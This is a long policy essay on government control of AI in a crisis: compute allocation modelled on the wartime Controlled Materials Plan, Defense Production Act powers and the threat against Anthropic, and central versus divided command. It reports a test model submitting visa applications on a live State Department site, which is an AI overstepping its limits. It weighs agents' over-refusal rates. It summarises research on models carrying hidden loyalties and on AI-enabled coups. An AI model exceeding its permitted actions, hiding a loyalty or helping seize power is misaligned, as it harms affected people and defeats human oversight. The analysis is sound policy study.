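1. Contractors and their subcontractors listed the metal needed for each product and sent the totals to the "claimant agency" they were working for, such as the War Department or the Navy.
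2. Each agency added up its needs and submitted them to the Board.
3. The Board compared the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
4. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
5. The contractors passed numbered shares down to their subcontractors, who attached the numbers to their orders. The mills honoured these numbers like ration tickets.

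The plan started with seven claimant agencies and had fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Manufacturers that sold to many kinds of customers got their metal directly from the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

The plan was less centralised than the scheme it replaced. The Board decided how much steel the Army got, and the Army decided how to divide it between tanks and trucks. Delivery no longer depended on ratings, because the approved orders were supposed to fit the supply. But the paperwork required thousands of people to process, and the plan did not become compulsory until July 1943.

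Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with transforming war production, since munitions output rose by nearly 80 percent between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reached a different conclusion from monthly figures, which show that output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Their statistical tests place the main acceleration for most types of munitions in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and a slowdown from late 1943. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, because orders fell. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that factories took time to build and that markets did much of the coordinating.

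The evidence is strong against the claim that the plan caused the surge. It is weaker on whether the plan put metal to better use, because total output doesn't show whether the country built the weapons it most needed. Companies may also have adjusted their orders after the announcement, eight months before they had to. For computing, this suggests that allotment can distribute scarce chips better than ratings do, but won't increase the supply.

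### Sharing 1,000 units of computing

Suppose a government at war has 1,000 servers cleared for secret work, and four users claim a total of 1,400. The last column assumes that an allocator has examined how each user would use the servers.

| User | Claim | Each has a different rating | All have the top rating | Equal percentage cut | Allotment by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military operations | 600 | 600 | 200 | 429 | 450 |
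| Intelligence | 300 | 300 | 300 | 214 | 200 |
| Cyber defence | 250 | 100 | 250 | 179 | 250 |
| Weapons laboratories | 250 | 0 | 250 | 178 | 100 |

If all four have different ratings, military operations get every server they asked for before cyber defence gets one. This is wasteful if the last 150 of those servers are only used to draft routine paperwork. If all four have the top rating, the outcome depends on who applied first. The table assumes that the laboratories applied first and military operations last.

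Some jobs can't be done fully with fewer servers, even if an equal cut seems fairer. If cyber defence needs 250 servers to watch every government network, an equal cut to 179 would leave some networks unwatched. The laboratories might be able to postpone simulations or run them on older machines, so the allocator gives cyber defence its full claim and the laboratories much less.

Equal cuts also reward exaggeration. If military operations claim 1,200 servers instead of 600, the claims total 2,000 and everyone gets half. Operations then receive the 600 they wanted, while the others drop to 150, 125 and 125. Wartime agencies behaved similarly. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that claims for carbon steel exceeded the expected supply by 27.5 percent in the last quarter of 1943. The Board granted about 86 percent of the amount claimed, still 10 percent more than it expected the mills to make.

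Over-allotment did little harm because agencies left some of their steel unused. In the third quarter they passed on only 93.2 percent of their allotments to contractors. An allocator of computing who expected the same rate could promise about 1,073 servers and have 1,000 in use. In a crisis, however, all the agencies may claim their full allotments at once, and there would not be enough servers.

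To allot servers by need, the allocator has to know how many each secure network has and when they are free. For each job, it also has to know the smallest useful number of servers, what would be lost with 50 fewer, and whether the work can wait. The Board had great trouble getting facts like these. A wartime discussion published by the U.S. Naval Institute reviewed possible sources, including agencies' own estimates, producers' order books and reports from the companies that used the metal, but found no satisfactory method.

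A modern allocator is better placed than the Board was, since a gateway can record every request and reveal which users exaggerate their needs. But the logs only measure how much computing a job uses, so somebody still has to judge how much the job matters. The allocator also has to act faster, because unused server time can't be stored the way leftover steel can. The Board allotted metal by the quarter, but a computing allocator should probably move spare capacity every day.

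### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War, and the government soon revived the Controlled Materials Plan. Under the plan's first version, Time reported, civilian producers would have to scramble for whatever metal was left. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire in 1953, including those that allowed the government to requisition property, set prices and wages, and settle labour disputes. The Act therefore no longer lets the government seize a data centre or a model's weights.

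Title I contains the remaining powers of compulsion. Its priorities power, which the Pentagon uses routinely, lets the government require a company to fill defence orders before anyone else's. The president can also require a capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. To control how a material is distributed among civilians, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the market.

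Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer financial support such as loans, subsidies and promises to buy. In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million under it for petroleum production and refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). An energy adviser quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* expected no short-term benefit, because American refineries have no spare capacity and take months to bring units back into service. Subsidies for chips or power stations could pay for the next data centre, but they would probably also be too slow to help much in a crisis next month.

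Title VII of the Defense Production Act covers information, definitions and cooperation. President Biden used it in an order, since rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training runs, their safety tests and the security of their model weights. Title VII also protects companies from some antitrust claims when they cooperate under an approved agreement, which developers could use to pool computers in an emergency. It also lets the government set up a reserve of volunteer executives.

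| Power | Computing capacity | Existing model | Retraining a model | Removing contractual limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Yes, ahead of other customers | Yes, on the supplier's usual terms | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | Probably, though largely untested | Probably | Disputed, with a weak case for the government | Disputed, with a stronger case for the government |
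| Loans, subsidies and purchases (Title III) | Yes, but slowly | Only if the supplier agrees to sell | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
| Information and cooperation (Title VII) | Reports, and voluntary pooling | Reports on tests and security | No | No |

Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap spending law that runs until December 11, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes an extension of the Act, apparently to the same date. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that, as of early December, OMB was preparing for another stopgap until March 31. Congress could extend the Act in that law too.

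If the Act lapses, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone argues that they may still place rated orders under some existing ones. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years. The first gap, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the fighting in the Gulf War. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) points out that a few provisions never expire. One of them shields companies from liability when they obey an order under the Act, which would matter to a cloud company that had to break commitments to its private customers.

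A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This condition might restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority. The bill would also end control over a material's civilian distribution after a year, with one possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

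### The threat against Anthropic

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, officials warned that the Pentagon could use the Act to obtain Claude on its own terms even if Anthropic refused. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat the same day. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected. Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to help the administration "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented.

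Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain risk designation. As a result, no court has ruled on it. In the most detailed legal analysis, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that what the Act allows depends on what the government demands.

The Pentagon already had access to Claude and objected to the ban on two uses. The law would clearly have supported a demand to be served before other customers, but its support for lifting the ban was less clear.

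A demand to drop those bans from the contract is a closer case. The government could argue that Claude is the same product with or without them, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. Federal regulations help Anthropic somewhat, because a company may normally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act's application to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

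The case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude is weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, notes that federal agencies have claimed the power to force companies to accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make, but argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and didn't. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous laws. The government's best answer is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. A court would then have to decide whether training a model is a form of speech. If it is, compelled retraining might violate the First Amendment.

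Ten years ago the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused the request. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a much vaguer statute, so the Pentagon would have a stronger legal position, but the case suggests that judges dislike ordering a company to build something at odds with its product.

The demand with the better legal case would also have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted. Claude Gov had no outside filter that could block a request, so without the contractual bans, only its trained refusals would have limited what the Pentagon could do with it. The question would be harder for other models that have safety filters. A developer that already gives government testers a version with the filters off could hardly claim that no such version exists, though it could still say that it doesn't sell one.

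Anthropic would probably have obeyed under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and asked a court for an emergency order. The outcome would probably have depended heavily on the judges, as it did in the later lawsuits over the designation. Baker observes that the possibility of using such a power can be enough to get an agreement, but in this case it wasn't. The government's position had also become awkward because, as Rozenshtein points out, it is difficult to call a company's technology both a security risk and so essential that the state must compel its supply.

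### Where the wartime comparison fails

The United States entered the Second World War with unused factories and workers, whereas chips, electricity and specialist staff limit the output of frontier AI. Foreign factories make most of the advanced chips, and an American order can't compel a factory in Taiwan to expand. New power connections can take years.

Wartime production also depended heavily on redirecting what already existed, which weakens this objection. According to figures in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, steel output in 1943 was only about twice its 1939 level, while aircraft output was more than 18 times as high. Government use of AI is still small enough for redirected capacity to meet much of the need. Even Maven's busiest reported day would have filled only a small part of a large commercial data centre. An accelerator used to answer shoppers' questions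 can switch to military work in hours, once officials have dealt with security. Training a new frontier model is harder to support this way because it may need much of a developer's capacity for months.

Developers also sell mainly to private customers. An agreement with a $200 million ceiling gives the Pentagon little leverage over a company that hopes for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Wartime firms began as civilian producers too. American factories made 4.7 million cars in 1937 and almost no tanks. International Silver made tableware before the war, and at its wartime peak it made surgical instruments, automatic rifles and three million gasoline bombs a month. These companies switched partly because the Board had banned their usual products and was offering to pay their costs.

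The reply is partly convincing, since a government in a desperate war could restrict commercial AI and become the developers' main customer. But this would be more disruptive than making households wait a few years to buy a car, because a hospital or bank that had built its work around a model would have to find another way to operate. The government would also have to replace the private revenue and investment that pay for the next model.

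The wartime comparison is weakest when applied to researchers. In 1942 a company could hand its drawings to a competitor, and Ford built bombers that another company had designed. Weights are even easier to copy than drawings, but they don't contain the knowledge needed to make a better model. Only a small number of people have that knowledge, and they can resign. During the war, a worker who left an essential job could lose his draft exemption. There is no draft today, and Title I explicitly excludes employment contracts.

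*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a blogger who used to work at a frontier developer, describes a hypothetical in which a government compels an AI company to cooperate. The government first obtains an existing model, which falls behind the competition within a quarter. It then forces the company to remove the model's refusals. Staff stop working late, the new version takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave. Investors and customers then leave too, until the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. The essay's main real-world evidence is that Meta hired leading researchers at enormous salaries and had still not caught up when the essay appeared.

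The scenario is invented and assumes that staff side with their employer against the state. In a war they believed in, many might work harder, as the physicists at Los Alamos did. But if they held back, the government would have trouble proving it. An inspector can count tanks leaving a factory, but can't easily tell whether a researcher is holding back or has run an experiment that failed. Under a cost-plus contract, the government would pay for the lost time in either case.

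## Deciding who is in command

A government that can ration computers and compel suppliers still has to decide who gives the orders. One option is central command, in which a single office has authority over what AI the state buys, who receives it and how officials use it. A state can also keep these powers separate.

### Four powers

- Buying means choosing suppliers and agreeing terms with them.
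- Allocating means deciding which agencies get models and computers, and how much of each.
- Authorising means deciding which tasks an agency may give a system, and with what checks.
- Giving orders means telling the system what to do in a particular case.

For the benefits office, GSA might negotiate the contract, the department's budget staff might allot the tokens, and its chief AI officer might approve using the model to summarize typed appeals. A caseworker then orders a summary of one appeal. None of these people can do much harm alone. An office with all four powers could buy a model, give it every spare server, approve a search of protesters' bank records and order the search the same day, without anyone else's agreement.

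The powers to buy AI systems, allocate servers and authorise tasks overlap somewhat even when different offices hold them. If the office that allocates servers gives an agency none, it has in effect forbidden that agency from using AI at all. If the buyer accepts a supplier's ban on a task, it has already made the decision for the office that authorises tasks, which was Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's terms.

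### Who holds the powers now

In the United States, GSA negotiates prices and standard terms for civilian agencies, which then place their own orders. The Pentagon buys for itself. Its Chief Digital and AI Office, which made the 2025 agreements with the four developers, has reported to Emil Michael since August 2025.

Each large civilian agency has a chief AI officer. Under OMB's guidance, this officer can exempt a particular high-impact use from a required safeguard, such as testing before deployment, but has to report the waiver to OMB. The president can give orders to agency heads, who direct their staff.

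Nobody allocates AI capacity across the whole government in peacetime. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, a research programme Trump created in November 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary is to build one AI platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. The mission serves scientists, so it doesn't allocate tokens to the benefits office.

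It is even less clear who can stop a developer from releasing a model. In mid-2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because someone had reportedly found a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials apparently improvising the decision. Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm. The essay concludes that authority over models now matters more than ownership of the companies, and that each such crisis will increase demand for a formal process.

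Britain also divides the powers. A central agency sets up framework agreements, departments buy through them, and the Ministry of Defence does much of its own buying. The Government Digital Service, part of the science department, sets standards and builds shared tools. Each department's most senior official answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Ministers give the orders, and in an emergency they can make temporary laws under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them.

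China concentrates political command far more, but leaves much of the buying and development to local governments and companies. In early 2025, many local governments installed DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own initiative. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials can influence a company through model registration, security reviews, procurement and access to computing, so they have little need to seize it. Seizing it could also drive away the engineers and commercial customers that the best Chinese laboratories depend on.

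| Power | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | GSA sets many civilian terms, agencies order, and the Pentagon buys for itself | A central agency sets up frameworks, and departments buy | Ministries, local governments and the military buy under national plans |
| Allocating | Each agency, within its budget | Each department, within Treasury limits | National and local planners, who can also steer private capacity |
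| Authorising | Chief AI officers and security officials, with separate rules for defence | Departments, under central guidance | State bodies under party direction |
| Giving orders | The president, agency heads and commanders | Ministers and commanders | Party leaders, who command the military through a commission that Xi Jinping chairs |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, according to the Hindustan Times. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members,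 and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside the government.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the launch of the White House AI task force that Trump had not said what powers it would have. The published parts of its charter give it no power over purchases or operations. The task force will plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing overregulation, and recommend improvements to the government's response "under existing authorities", as quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches.

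The task force has 120 days to report. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts from October 15, when the group adopted its charter, putting the deadline at February 12, 2027. MeriTalk dates the task force from October 4, which would make the deadline February 1. At its first meeting, the group commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

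Even so, the group has influence. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Michael is designing the process by which developers will report such incidents. Michael also oversees the Pentagon's AI office and negotiated against Anthropic before its designation. A developer that reports a fault to him is therefore reporting it to a major customer and, in Anthropic's case, an opponent in court. It would be better for developers to report to an official who has no part in buying.

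Several members also have their own powers. Hegseth can order the Pentagon to buy or stop buying a model, whether or not the task force recommends it. If the members agree, they could act almost like a central command without any new legal authority. Agreement may be hard to reach, though. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the cabinet's factions as fiercely divided.

Later news has not changed the group's formal position. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI cases and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or seek charges. On December 3, officials met companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed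 to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to aim for a board committee's first compliance review by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make the accord more concrete, but they apply to the developers' own controls.

Democrats in Congress have objected that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards. An earlier national commission wanted something more permanent. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership* describes the commission's plan for a technology council that the vice president would chair and a new presidential assistant would run day to day. Congress will also get advice from the Pentagon. Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* gives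 January 31, 2027 as the deadline for a largely public report on the department's AI future.

### What one centre would gain and lose

A central buyer has more bargaining power than a small agency, which is why GSA could put its own clause into suppliers' contracts. It can also share scarce experts among agencies. If each of the 28 agencies with AI contracts needed twelve specialists to negotiate, test and secure its models, the government would have to recruit 336. If a central team of sixty did the common work and each agency had three specialists for its own tasks, the total would be 144.

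The other advantages are security and speed. The government would have fewer copies of the weights to guard and could authorize a model once for all agencies. In a crisis, an allocator who can see all the government's servers can move work to idle ones within hours.

The drawback is that a central mistake affects everyone. Suppose four suppliers each have a 5 percent chance of a serious interruption in a given year. On average, the government loses the same amount of service whether it relies on one supplier or divides its work evenly among the four. But relying on one supplier carries a 1 in 20 chance of an interruption everywhere, while the chance that all four have one in the same year is 1 in 160,000 if the interruptions are unrelated. The real chance is higher because suppliers share chips and data centres.

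A central office can hold contracts with all four suppliers, so this is more an argument against relying on a single supplier than against having a single buyer. But a central office can also cut off a supplier on its own. In 2026, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Schedule, which closed both of the company's routes to civilian buyers.

Competition would suffer most in products that only governments buy, such as models for classified networks with no outside connection. A developer that lost a single national contract might lay off the team that built its version, and the government would have fewer bidders next time. For ordinary chat services, private customers would probably keep losing bidders in business.

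Most of these benefits come from centralising purchases, tests and spare capacity. None of them requires the same office to decide which citizens an agency may investigate, or to order the investigation. The strongest reason to give that office these two powers as well is speed, but they are also the powers with which one person's bad judgement would do the most damage.

### A single national AI project

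Some proposals would go further and put development itself under one authority. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make such a project safer if the US government creates one, without taking a position on whether it should.

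She says the project should have four priorities but lists only three. It should keep assessing how hard it is to get a smarter-than-human system to behave as intended. It should keep the option of abandoning the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can build AGI safely. It should also plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds, including how to use an advantage over other countries without using violence or provoking an attack.

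Her seven safety features would mostly work without a single project.

| Feature | What the project would do | Does it need one project? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing and when a model shows a listed ability, and protect staff who dissent | No |
| Pause protocols | Let technical staff halt a training run, with senior approval for a longer pause | No, but competing developers may carry on |
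| Board oversight | Require independent experts to approve new training and risky internal uses | No, if Congress gives a regulator similar powers |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Keep the people who estimate the risk separate from those who manage it | No |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises, including theft of the weights and a power grab inside the project | No, an existing agency could host it |
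| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI | No, and it could sit outside the main project |
| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI systems have over research | No |

The pause protocols are the measure most likely to need a single project. Companies that fear a competitor have a reason to weaken the threshold at which they promise to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that one government project could set a single threshold without that worry. Congress could instead impose the same threshold on every American developer, but inspectors would have to check that each company applied it honestly. Neither arrangement would remove the competitive pressure from China.

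Any developer could use the details of her proposal. A worker who suspected danger could ask a designated colleague to stop training. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so it couldn't talk them out of stopping. The worker might then have an hour to justify the pause, and longer pauses would need approval at higher levels. Before each new stage, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. The president could order a halt alone but would need the board's agreement to resume work.

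These controls govern how the project builds and tests a model. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to confine the board to technical safety, leaving strategic uses to other officials, and excludes the danger of concentrated power from her study. A model could therefore pass every check and still work reliably for a president who intended to stay in office illegally.

### Seizing power with few helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines that danger. It starts from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate: soldiers to obey, officials to process arrests, and engineers to keep communications running. Enough refusals can defeat the attempt. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's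 cooperation.

They identify three ways this could happen:

1. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with systems built to obey that leader personally.
2. Somebody involved in training could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would hide until it was useful.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to a model much better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, strategy or weapons design.

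Central command makes the first and third easier. It can also spread the effects of the second, because a single tampered model would serve the whole government. An acceptance test would probably miss a secret loyalty, so a buyer would need to audit in depth how the developer trained the model.

The argument depends on what future systems can do. Today's models can't arrest anyone or hold a bridge, and a would-be dictator would still need people with weapons. But AI could make refusal less effective without replacing everyone. A few hundred loyal officers could do more with systems that found every opponent, wrote the warrants and monitored colleagues for disloyalty. No government has seized power this way, so the evidence comes from historical coups and predictions about technology. The safeguards are easier to adopt before anyone needs them, which justifies acting on weaker evidence than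 one would normally want.

Davidson and colleagues propose rules that governments can write into contracts and procedures. Government AI should not serve partisan interests. The armed forces should buy systems from several providers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Procurement terms should require developers to test their models for secret loyalties, protect them from tampering and share information about what they can do. Governments should avoid a single national AI project unless they need it to reduce some other risk, and should design any such project to prevent a coup.

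The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers, which gives it some protection against a secret loyalty in one company's model but none against a commander who can direct all of the models. A limit on what one person can direct is hard to apply in the United States because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. A workable version might require every order to armed or surveillance systems to pass through human officers in separate units. Those officers would still have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, so a president would have to persuade or replace many of them to get an unlawful order carried out.

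### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when their users tell them to do otherwise. Agents without this limit, which the paper calls "AI henchmen", might break the law whenever doing so helped the person they served. The paper argues that the limit matters most in government, where the state's power can do the greatest harm. The law could make this design a condition of deployment.

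The obvious objection is that a machine should not judge whether a government action is legal. Lawyers disagree about many such actions, and courts settle those disagreements. A model has only part of the facts, may misread the law, and can't be held accountable in court for its decision. People could die if an agent wrongly refused to direct an ambulance or block a cyberattack.

Suppose agents receive a million orders a day, of which 100 are illegal. If they recognise 95 percent of the illegal orders and wrongly refuse 1 percent of the lawful ones, they will refuse 95 illegal orders and 9,999 lawful ones. About 99 percent of refusals would be mistakes, and staff would soon look for a way to turn refusals off. If the error rate on lawful orders fell to 1 in 10,000, the agents would wrongly refuse about 100 a day, which a small team of lawyers could review.

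An agent therefore has to refuse only orders that are clearly unlawful. Military law similarly requires soldiers to disobey an order that any person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but generally to obey one whose legality is debatable. An agent could refuse clearly unlawful orders and send debatable ones to a human lawyer. It would still make mistakes, as people do, but obeying every order also amounts to judging them all lawful.

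Someone has to decide which interpretation of the law the agent follows. An executive order Trump signed in February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. An agent that followed those opinions would refuse unlawful orders from an official acting alone, but it would offer no protection against a president whose attorney general was willing to declare his orders legal. An agent trained on statutes and court decisions would be more independent, but officials would object that the developer had chosen which rulings count.

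Developers may also hesitate to supply law-following agents that the government has not asked for. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks, so the Pentagon might call a law-following model a supply chain risk. Suppliers would be safer if Congress required agents to follow the law, in a statute with a short list of prohibited acts and a procedure for disputed cases.

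### One order under three arrangements

Suppose protests over a disputed election spread to six cities. The president declares an emergency and orders every agency to use its AI systems to identify and locate the organisers within 24 hours. The attorney general says this is lawful, civil liberties groups sue the same evening, and no court has yet ruled.

| | One command | Present US arrangement | Divided powers |
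|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The head of one office | Dozens of agency heads, plus their technical staff | An allocator and a separate authorising body |
| Likely time to start | Hours | Days to weeks | Hours for a small operation, longer for a large one |
| Checks before it starts | That official's conscience | Privacy and spending laws, contracts, and refusals by staff | A judge's approval, minimum service levels and the agents' own refusals |
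| Main weakness | The president can replace the official | The delay is accidental and affects good orders too | A real emergency may outgrow the exception |

If one office commands all of a government's AI systems, one official can order the benefits, tax and health systems redirected with a single signature. The office already controls the servers and has authority over every use, so its staff can carry out the order overnight. A court could stop the operation later, but by then the government might hold the organisers in custody.

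Under the present arrangement, more people would have to cooperate. The Privacy Act generally requires a law enforcement agency to ask in writing for particular records held by another agency. Money that Congress provided for processing benefits can't simply pay for a police operation. Engineers would also have to connect systems from different suppliers. Some contracts, such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon, restrict domestic surveillance.

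This resistance may be weaker than it looks, given how quickly several agencies dropped Claude when Trump told them to. Stopping a service is easier than connecting millions of records, so the comparison is imperfect. But agencies have good reasons to adopt shared gateways and standard connections. As they do, the technical obstacles will shrink, and citizens will lose any protection those obstacles gave them.

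If powers were divided, one office could still buy models and move spare capacity, but it could not approve its own use of them. Essential services would keep a guaranteed minimum of capacity, so the benefits office could keep deciding appeals. AI agents would refuse a few clearly illegal acts, and an inspector general and congressional committees would receive logs that the operators couldn't alter. The emergency exception could follow the law on intelligence surveillance, which lets the attorney general approve urgent monitoring first and apply to a court within seven days.

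That exception should limit the number of people who can be surveilled, perhaps to 200 named suspects, with a judge's approval for any more. A limit on computing, such as a tenth of the government's servers, would still permit mass surveillance. At the efficiency assumed in the earlier hosting example, 100 servers process about 34 billion tokens a day, enough to profile about 685,000 people if each profile takes 50,000 tokens.

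If the unrest hid a real plot involving thousands of people, that limit could delay the response by crucial hours. Duty judges, available at any time, would reduce the delay but not remove it. The president might also dismiss the officials who enforced the limit, and the Supreme Court has been sceptical of laws that protect executive officials from dismissal. Congress could make the limit harder to evade by writing it into the statute that funds the servers. Protesters would still depend on the courts to enforce it quickly, and the California court took 27 days to suspend the order against Anthropic.
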